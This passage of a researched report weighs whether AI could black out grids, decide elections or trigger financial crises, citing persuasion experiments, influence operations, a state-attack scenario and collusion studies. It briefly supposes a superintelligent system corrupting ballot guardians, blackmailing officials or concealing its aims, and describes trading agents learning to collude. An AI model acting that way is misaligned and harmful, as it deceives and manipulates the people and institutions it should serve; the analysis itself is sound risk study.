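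The past attacks stayed small partly because each site took skilled work. An AI system that could adapt to different equipment at hundreds of sites would remove that limit, even if it used only familiar methods. So even if AI mainly increases the scale of attacks, as the NCSC expects, it could still cause much wider disruption.

### How long an outage the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that an AI-assisted attack could cut off a town or district for some hours. People have already caused several short local outages, and models can now do much of the work without human help. Attackers and tested models have already separately shown the abilities such an attack would need.

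A week-long failure is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Ransomware has closed a major pipeline for almost that long, and a similar attack could shut down a water or fuel company for as long. No cyberattack has kept a regional grid down for a week. Doing so would probably require attacking hundreds of sites at once, damaging equipment that is slow to replace, or attacking again during the repairs. A badly designed AI controller could also keep a grid down that long if many companies used it and none could operate without it.

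Nothing in the record suggests that an outage would be permanent. People rebuild power systems even after bombing, so a lasting failure would require an adversary able to stop them for years. MIRI thinks a superintelligent system could prevent rebuilding for that long. It bases this claim on its general argument that such a system could overpower people, and evidence about hacking can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

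Better tests could narrow the uncertainty about week-long failures. AISI or a grid operator could build a full-scale copy of a regional control system, with real protection relays and staff who defend and repair it, and measure how long an AI attacker could keep the power off. Hinton's forecast would look much less likely if strong models rarely managed more than a few hours. If they repeatedly kept the power off for days, governments would have reason to immediately buy spare transformers and train more repair crews.

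A real incident would be more persuasive than any test. An AI-run attack that blacked out a region for several days, despite working manual controls, would show that the old limits no longer held. If capable models were widely available for several years and attacks on grids still ended within hours, that would be good evidence that the limits still held, at least against AI of that strength.

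## Whether AI could decide an election

Anyone who wants to decide an election must change voters' minds or interfere with the vote itself, and AI could help with both. It could persuade voters in conversation, fill public discussion with invented people, fake an event just before polling day, or break into voter rolls and counting systems. Experiments show that AI is very persuasive, but there is no convincing evidence that it has yet decided a national election.

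### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

The largest experiments took place in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults and asked them how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them. They ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

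The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to tell stories or make moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The researchers also made a small, downloadable model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick the best of at least 12 draft replies. A campaign would therefore not need the most advanced system.

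More persuasive models also made more mistakes. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Among 2,306 Americans, the model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were about 10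 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-wing candidate.

These shifts were larger than those usually reported for political adverts, but they measure support on a 100-point scale, not votes. A person whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote for someone else. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and had agreed to take part.

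### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Both tried to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

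| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap only slightly. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various groups of humans.

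Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change behaviour, and found it more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The new results cast some doubt on that prediction, although neither giving to charity nor changing one's mind about a policy is clearly against one's interests.

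### Why real campaigns have much smaller effects

Political scientists have long found that campaigns change few minds. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on door-knocking, phone calls, letters and adverts in the United States. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed opinions, but the change had usually faded by polling day.

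Voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. They can also ignore a campaign's messages, whereas participants in a paid study have agreed to give their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that few people may choose to have a long, demanding political discussion outside a survey.

Still, none of the campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied could give every voter 15 minutes with a patient, well-informed advocate, and AI makes that affordable. Their finding is a good reason to expect small effects, but AI's effects could be larger than the ones they measured.

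### How many votes a persuasive AI could move

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter most:

change in margin = 2 × reach × switching × persistence

Reach is the share of voters who complete a conversation with the AI. Switching is the share of those people who change their vote as a result, and persistence is the share of switchers who still hold their new choice on polling day. The factor of 2 accounts for each switcher taking a vote from one candidate and giving it to the other.

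In a hypothetical election with a million voters, a campaign gets 5% of them, or 50,000 people, to complete a conversation. If 4% of those people switch, the campaign gains 2,000 supporters. If 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, 800 remain, and the margin moves by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. That is smaller than Joe Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia, which was about 0.24 points.

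| Case | Reach | Switching | Persistence | Change in margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people respond | 1% | 4% | 40% | 0.03 |
| Main example | 5% | 4% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Conversations on the eve of the vote | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0.40 |
| A widely used AI assistant | 40% | 4% | 40% | 1.28 |

The 4% is an assumption, and it would be close to zero if field results were as weak as Kalla and Broockman's. The calculation also leaves out rival campaigns. If one reached 4% of voters with an equally good AI, the change in the main example would shrink from 0.16 points to 0.03. So AI could decide a very close race, but a campaign would need an unusually large reach, or AI that its rivals lacked, to overturn a lead of several points.

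AI could have the largest effect through voters who bring political questions to it themselves, as many already do, without any campaign contacting them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. Groups on both the left and the right now study how chatbots describe candidates and which sources they use. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs one of the groups on the right.

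Most of these exchanges are probably quick searches for facts, which would move far fewer votes than a full conversation. But people already talk to popular assistants, so a company that secretly biased one, or a superintelligent system that controlled one, would not have to persuade anyone to start. Existing models also differ in their political leanings, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Invented people in public discussion

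AI could also influence people by misleading them about what their neighbours think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate ordinary social life. In a town debating whether to close its hospital, 300 such agents might pose for months as nurses, parents and retired bus drivers. When one agent's complaint about waiting times attracts sympathy, the others repeat it in their own words. Residents may then conclude that almost everyone opposes the closure, even if no single post persuaded them.

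*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the danger in Africa, uses "swarm" only for agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to responses and work with some independence. This definition excludes simple botnets (networks of automated accounts) and sets of false personas under close human direction. The paper finds that the components of a swarm already exist, but that nobody has proved fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

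The campaigns that investigators have caught relied more on people. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. They also said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. In response to a report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for the nationalist.

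The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories in established outlets generally reached more people than fake accounts did. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI makes content cheap to produce, but an operation still has to get it in front of people in a credible way.

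OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that tried to exploit American worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that their messages spread meaningfully. Operators' own reports are a poor guide to success, because the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused.

These findings of limited reach cover only known operations, so they probably understate the problem. OpenAI can see how people use its own products, but not what a group does with a downloaded model on private computers. A swarm that passed as a real community would also be the hardest kind to catch.

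### Faked events and AI-made adverts

A fake released just before an election could affect the result even if it were soon exposed, because people might vote before they learned it was fake. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared to catch Michal Šimečka, a leading opposition politician, discussing how to rig the vote. The country's pre-election silence made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost by about five points, but nobody has shown that the recording changed enough votes to decide the result. In January 2024, an automated call in a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won.

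The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI content from elections around that time. They found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the major 2024 elections.

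American political campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms as they did in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the adverts. One advert showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

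The spending seems to have had little effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points to heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of a person), won the Texas Senate race. Election results alone cannot measure the effect of adverts, since Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. But if AI adverts were powerful, Republicans should have gained some visible advantage from buying nine-tenths of them. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use them.

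Experts also worry that fakes will make voters doubt what is real, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as AI-made. Chatbots are not much help with such doubts. In tests by the Brennan Center, an American institute that studies democracy, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

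AI was also a political issue in 2026, which is easy to confuse with its use to influence elections. If a voter rejects a candidate for supporting a new data centre, AI has affected the result only as an issue, as roads or taxes might. According to Xinhua, AI companies also spent millions of dollars on lobbying against regulation and shaping politics before the midterms. That spending could sway an election even if no adverts were made with AI.

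### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote after a campaign centred on TikTok. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign.

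The public evidence suggests that the promotion of Georgescu was coordinated, but it includes little about what AI contributed, and nobody has measured how many votes the promotion moved. It is also unclear who was responsible, since Romanian journalists later reported that a rival party had paid for part of the online campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025.

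Romania is therefore good evidence that online manipulation can stop an election from producing a winner, but weak evidence that AI can choose the winner. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a country would only need to create enough suspicion to make the result untrustworthy. A court might then have to choose between accepting a tainted vote and cancelling millions of honest votes.

### Voter rolls and counting systems

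Hackers have attacked election computers before. Days before Ukraine's presidential election in 2014, intruders damaged the election commission's network. They also planted software that would have shown a false winner on the commission's website, but staff removed the software shortly before the results came in. The paper ballots were safe. In 2016, Russian hackers copied voter records in Illinois, but the US Senate's intelligence committee found no evidence that they changed any votes.

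AI models that can take over a simulated company network could plausibly break into a poorly defended registration database. Suppose a hacker deletes 10,000 voters from the roll in a city that favours one candidate by 70% to 30%. Officials restore most of the registrations from a backup or let the voters cast provisional ballots, which count once staff confirm that the voter is eligible, but 2,000 people leave without voting. The favoured candidate loses 1,400 votes and the rival loses 600, so the margin shifts by 800 votes in the rival's favour. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, when George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but not in Georgia in 2020, when the margin was 11,779.

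Changing the count itself is harder where voters mark paper ballots. Officials can compare a random sample of the ballots with the reported result and continue until they have strong evidence that the right candidate won. For one common type of audit, which has at most a 10% chance of missing a wrong winner, the expected sample in a two-candidate race is roughly

ballots to check = 4.6 / margin²

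Auditing a 10-point lead requires checking about 460 paper ballots, and auditing a one-point lead requires about 46,000. The audit's reliability does not depend on the hacker's skill, because software cannot alter ink on paper. The audit offers no protection if officials skip it, if voters leave no paper record, or if an insider tampers with the ballots. A superintelligent system would probably have more success corrupting or deceiving the people who guard the ballots than hacking the counting machines.

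### What a superhuman persuader would have to overcome

Greater intelligence does not remove the main obstacles to persuasion. Much of AI's measured advantage came from producing more text, but voters have limited time and can read only so fast. Many have held their loyalties for decades. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of a psychological limit on how far people can be persuaded. Their 2025 results suggest that 100 times more computing power would add only about 3.2 points to a model's persuasive effect.

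That estimate comes from older models and extends a trend beyond what has been observed. A superintelligent system might also find methods that no experiment has tried. It could befriend people over several years, or focus on a few hundred party officials, judges and candidates instead of the public. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of blackmail, which does not require changing anyone's opinion. Secure ballots and sceptical voters would protect less against such methods than they do against adverts.

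A large field experiment could measure how well today's AI persuades real voters. Researchers could invite people from the electoral register to talk with an AI, then randomly assign half of those who accept to discuss the election and the other half to discuss an unrelated subject. After polling day, they would ask both groups how they voted. If the election conversation switched 4% of people and 40% of that effect lasted until polling day, the groups would differ by 1.6 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 15,000 people in each group and, if one in ten accepted, 300,000 invitations. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would dilute the difference to 0.16 points and require about 1.5 million people in each group.

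A difference close to zero would suggest that Kalla and Broockman's finding still holds when the campaigner is an AI. If the difference were one or two points, close elections could depend on who controls the assistants that voters use every day, and governments would have good reason to audit those assistants before each vote.

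## Whether AI could cause a financial crisis

Hinton's forecast for 2027 covers finance as well as electricity. In one account of the interview, he predicts that AI will take the financial system offline for a week. Regulators take the threat of attack seriously, but they also worry that AI trading programs could cause a failure without an attacker, by all selling at once or learning to collude against other investors. Banks and markets have survived many frauds, outages and crashes, so whether a loss spreads matters more than how large it is at first.

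### How a loss becomes a crisis

A bank's owners bear its losses first. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and owes £94 billion to depositors and other lenders, which leaves £6 billion for its owners. If thieves stole £1 billion, the bank could still repay everyone it owes. Real cyber losses have mostly been small by this standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the cyber loss a financial firm might suffer once in a decade has grown from about $300 million in 2017 to $2.2 billion. A large international bank could cover that from a few months' profits.

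In a crisis, damage spreads from firm to firm, and at the start it can spread through a shared supplier. Engineers call this correlated failure, when many systems fail together because they share a component or supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

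Forced sales spread losses by pushing prices down. In September 2022, British government bonds fell in value, and pension funds that had borrowed against them had to sell bonds to raise cash quickly. Those sales pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The Bank of England broke the cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

Lenders can also stop lending to banks and investment funds, which rely on short-term loans, some lasting only overnight. If lenders cannot tell which borrowers are in trouble, they may refuse to renew loans to any of them, and healthy firms then run out of cash. Depositors can lose confidence in the same way. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank each had good reason to leave before the others did, and they withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

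A collapse in the share prices of AI companies could also cause a crisis, even if no AI system attacked anyone or traded badly. The collapse would happen because investors had overestimated what AI would earn. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 discusses this risk separately from the dangers of AI-assisted hacking.

### Attacks on systems that many banks share

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back because of its hacking ability. Within a day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of major American banks. A week later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". By mid-May, authorities in Australia, the euro area, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had also issued statements or summoned bank chiefs,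 as Rodríguez Fernández recounts.

Cyberattacks have become cheap. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a full attack on a company network with Mythos Preview costs between $5,000 and $10,000 in computing. At the model's success rate of three in ten on AISI's undefended test network, each success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. Attempts on a real bank would fail more often. Some other models cost as little as $50 to $100 per attempt, but that helps an attacker only if the model can complete the attack.

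AI also gives banks less time to repair their software. Suppose a supplier fixes a flaw in a program that 200 banks use to send payments. The published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need three weeks to build a working attack, and banks need five days to test and install the fix, the banks finish with more than two weeks to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, all 200 banks are exposed for the same four days. The banks could skip the testing, but a bad update can itself stop payments, as CrowdStrike's update showed.

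The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, calls such periods "unpatchable time windows". In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it concludes that the new models have caused a lasting increase in systemic cyber risk and that no existing framework fully deals with this risk. It expects attackers to have the advantage for the next few years but defenders to gain more in the long run.

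Some of the increase in known software flaws is good news, because these flaws are known through someone reporting them, which is the first step towards a repair. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 new critical flaws a day in widely used software after 1 April 2026, up from about ten a day between 2022 and 2025. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement.

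Banco de España, Spain's central bank, was calmer than the ESRB. Its *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and advised against alarmist readings. The disagreement is partly due to timing. The Spanish analysis appeared in the spring and treated the model's abilities as unconfirmed, while the ESRB drew on AISI's test results. The two also address different questions, because a risk can grow a great deal and still be far from causing a crisis. Banco de España usefully specifies that attacks would cause a crisis only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a supplier that many banks use.

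Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter to G20 finance ministers in August 2026, he named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI (FSB, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to ensure that they and their main suppliers could recover from an attack. The second request matters more for preventing a crisis, because a successful attack will do limited damage if the victims are operating again by the next morning.

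### The ESRB's worst case

The ESRB describes three hypothetical scenarios and gives none of them a probability. In the mildest, criminals attack small banks and cryptocurrency companies. Savers move their money to larger banks, and one bank fails, but the wider system copes. In another, foreign spies settle quietly into the networks of large banks and central banks, where they steal secrets for years while everything keeps working. Only the third scenario ends in systemic disruption:

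1. A hostile state obtains a frontier model. Intelligence agencies find out, but expect it to attack defence companies, energy and water.
2. The state instead uses the model to find flaws in payment systems and in the clearing and settlement systems that complete trades between buyers and sellers. It also prepares a disinformation campaign.
3. The operators of those systems catch some of the intrusions and miss the most sophisticated ones. European institutions have no comparable model of their own and no common way to share warning signs.
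4. The state begins to fear that it can no longer hide its use of the model. It attacks early, with whatever access it has, and launches the disinformation at the same time.
5. The operators' backup arrangements cannot absorb so many failures at once.
6. The state leaks the model to criminals and activists, who attack other institutions during the confusion.
7. Important financial services fail, and the damage to the EU's financial sector is severe and lasting.

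Several of these steps have some basis in real events. Unequal access to models was a problem in the first half of 2026, when American institutions received the new models before EU institutions did. Anthropic later gave some EU institutions access, then withdrew it, citing American export controls.

The fifth step is the weakest, because the ESRB assumes that the backups fail and does not estimate how likely that is. It also doesn't estimate how long payments would stop, and leaves out any response by central banks. The early attack in the fourth step could easily fall short too. The attackers of Poland's energy companies had months to prepare and still caused almost no loss of power or heat.

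### How long could payments stop before people panicked?

An interrupted payment system can leave a bank short of cash even if nobody has lost money. Suppose Bank A has £1 billion in cash, has to pay out £3 billion today and expects £2.5 billion from Bank B. An attack then disables Bank B's computers. Bank A is now £2 billion short, and the people waiting for its payments may be short too. A central bank can stop the shortage from spreading by lending Bank A £2 billion overnight against its bonds. Once Bank B's computers recover, its payment arrives and Bank A can repay the loan.

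The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused a similar disruption by destroying offices and telephone lines that much of Wall Street depended on. The New York Stock Exchange stayed closed until 17 September, and some banks struggled to send payments. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending to banks rose from about $200 million to about $45 billion on 12 September, then fell back within days. The market closure did not cause a financial crisis, but most of the payment system kept running and the cause of the disruption was obvious.

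Cyberattacks have caused the early stages of this process on a smaller scale. A ransomware attack on the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023 disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion of assets backed by US government debt. Banco de España also cites a study that found an attack on a technology supplier disrupted payments and left banks short of cash, and another that linked attacks on small banks to withdrawals by their depositors. None of these cases led to a general panic.

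Altered records would be harder to deal with than stopped payments. A central bank can lend to Bank A because both know what Bank A owns and owes. If intruders had been changing account balances for a month, and the backups had copied the changes, nobody would know whether Bank A was short of £2 billion or £20 billion. Staff would have to rebuild the accounts from the records of customers and other banks, and lenders would have good reason to hold back their money until that was done. This is the most plausible way for an attack to cause a crisis, but it is much harder than breaking in, because the intruders would have to change records unnoticed for long enough to corrupt the backups too.

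A superintelligence would presumably be better than any state at altering records unnoticed. But as with the power grid, it would have little reason to cause a collapse while it still depended on the financial system, so its behaviour might at first look more like the ESRB's spying scenario than its worst-case one.

### The Bank of England's planned test

The Bank of England intends to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

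The Bank has scheduled a separate exercise for December 2026, in which authorities will practise coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. It is also updating the security tests in which specialists attack individual firms' defences. Since July it has run a forum where banks with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators and the NCSC.

The 2027 test will probably not show how likely a crisis is. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the series is exploratory, and large firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. Findings from the current round, about a failure at a cloud computing provider, are not due until summer 2027. In an earlier round, firms modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption, and a model can miss the weakness an attacker would use.

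A stronger test would use a working copy of a national payment system. AI attackers would try to stop it and corrupt its records, and the operators would have to rebuild it from backups. If the operators repeatedly restored accurate accounts within a day, the ESRB's fifth step would look unlikely. If rebuilding took more than a week, or different banks' restored records disagreed, governments would have strong reason to pay for better backups before addressing the rest of the scenario.

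### When trading programs sell together

Trading programs could cause trouble even if nobody uses them with hostile intent. Algorithms already account for about 70% of trading in American shares, according to figures that Rodríguez Fernández cites. Many of these algorithms follow fixed rules that people wrote, but an AI agent can choose its own response to news its makers never considered.

Few financial firms give agents that much freedom so far. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the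 use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited.

The committee is concerned that agents at different firms could respond to the same information in the same way, even if each agent does what its owner intended. For example, suppose five funds hold the same bond, which trades at 100, and each has a rule to sell its holding if the price falls to a certain level. Bad news pushes the price down to 95.

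| Sale rules | Final price if each fund's sale lowers the price by 2 | Final price if each fund's sale lowers the price by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All five funds sell at 95 | 85 | 75 |
| The funds sell at 95, 92, 89, 86 and 83 | 93 | 75 |

When each sale lowers the price only slightly, identical rules make all five funds sell at once, and the price drops to 85. With staggered rules, only one fund sells, and the price drops to 93, which is too high to trigger the next sale. But if each sale lowers the price by 4, staggering the rules doesn't help, because each sale triggers another until all five funds have sold. Varied rules protect a market only when there are enough buyers to keep each sale from pushing the price down to the next fund's limit.

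The damage can also reach firms that did not use the rule. Suppose a sixth fund bought £100 million of the bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million borrowed from a bank. If the price falls to 93, the fund loses £7 million but can still repay the bank. If it falls to 85, the bonds are worth £5 million less than the debt, so the bank may lose money too and could start refusing loans to other funds.

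Investors already behave this way without AI. The Bank of England notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Some of them appear to have sold French bonds in 2026 as prices fell, which made the fall worse, although little of the damage spread to other countries. AI agents would add to this weakness by acting faster and, if many firms used similar models, more alike.

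### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

One experiment suggests that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 paper published at the Federal Reserve, economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

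A trader who ignores a good hint and copies the others is herding. If many traders do this, a few mistaken early trades can push the price far from the asset's value. The language models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had, and they herded less. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

The result depended on the instructions. Models told to maximise profit could be led to herd when copying others was the most profitable choice. The models also showed some human biases, presumably picked up from their training data.

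This evidence counts against the fear that AI traders will copy one another, but funds can sell together without copying. In the experiment, each trader had a separate hint. Five real funds that ask the same model to read the same central bank announcement would in effect receive the same hint. All five could then make the same sale, even if each decided independently and rationally. The experiment did not test this scenario, which is closer to what the Bank of England fears.

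### Programs that learn to collude

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about AI trading since at least 2024. In a speech that year he described two dangers, which FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* summarises as a "brittle and highly correlated" market and trading agents whose incentives conflict with the public good. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Jakubowski's (2026) *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reports that his November 2026 speech also warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much).

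Ordinary profit-seeking can lead programs to collude, even though they hold no meetings and sign no agreements. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at £100 is really worth £110. Every 100 shares they buy between them raise the price by 40p, and both pay the final price. Each trader can buy 600 shares or 800, and the table gives one trader's profit.

| One trader's order | Profit if the rival buys 600 | Profit if the rival buys 800 |
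|---|---|---|
| 600 shares | £3,120 | £2,640 |
| 800 shares | £3,520 | £2,880 |

Each trader earns more by buying 800 shares, whatever the other does, so competing traders both buy 800 and make £2,880 each. If both bought fewer, they would make £3,120 each. The share price would then be £104.80 instead of £106.40, which is further from the share's real value, and the people who sold to them would receive less.

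Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in a simulated market that learning programs can arrive at this kind of restraint by themselves. The informed traders in that market were simple programs that learned by trial and error which orders paid best. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate, yet they earned more than competing traders would have.

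The programs came to collude in two ways. Where prices carried a clear signal of what others were doing, a program responded to an unexpected price move by trading aggressively for a while. This made it unprofitable to trade more than the others, so the programs held back. Where prices were too noisy for that, the programs colluded because they learned poorly. A program might try a large order, lose money through bad luck and never try one again. Because all the programs learned in the same flawed way, they all became too cautious. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity", and it shows that programs don't have to be clever to collude.

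This kind of collusion is unfair to other investors, but it would not directly cause a crisis. It could make one worse by leaving markets less liquid and prices less accurate, so that forced sales do more damage. An agent might also learn something more dangerous, for example that it earns the most when prices swing wildly. The study is good evidence that collusion can emerge, but the simulated programs were much simpler than current AI agents and traded in an artificial market, so it is weak evidence of how often collusion will happen.

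### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs have already caused large, fast disruptions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program began selling $4.1 billion worth of stock index futures, which are contracts that let investors bet on the whole share market, for an American fund company. It sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs raised that volume by passing the contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster.

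The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close. Many automated traders switched off, which removed buyers as prices fell. A few shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchange's computers then paused futures trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices had recovered about 36 minutes after the selling program started. Experts still dispute how much the program contributed to the crash.

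A software failure nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Staff had not copied new software to one of its eight servers, and old code on that server sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes the firm made more than four million unwanted trades and lost over $460 million. Investors put in $400 million within days, and a rival later bought the company.

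Neither event became a crisis, because the losses did not spread from firm to firm. The flash crash ended before most lenders could demand more collateral from funds, and nothing had happened to the companies whose shares had fallen, so bargain hunters had good reason to buy. If it had happened just before the market closed, funds might have had to value their holdings at absurd prices overnight. Knight's large losses fell on Knight alone, and its trading partners received their money.

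### Halts, reversals and central-bank lending

Trading halts work well against sudden mistakes. After the flash crash, American regulators strengthened them, and a 7% fall in the main share index now stops the whole market for 15 minutes. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive. It helps less when sellers need cash, because they will still need it when trading resumes. Many bonds also trade privately between banks and investors, so no exchange can stop every sale at once.

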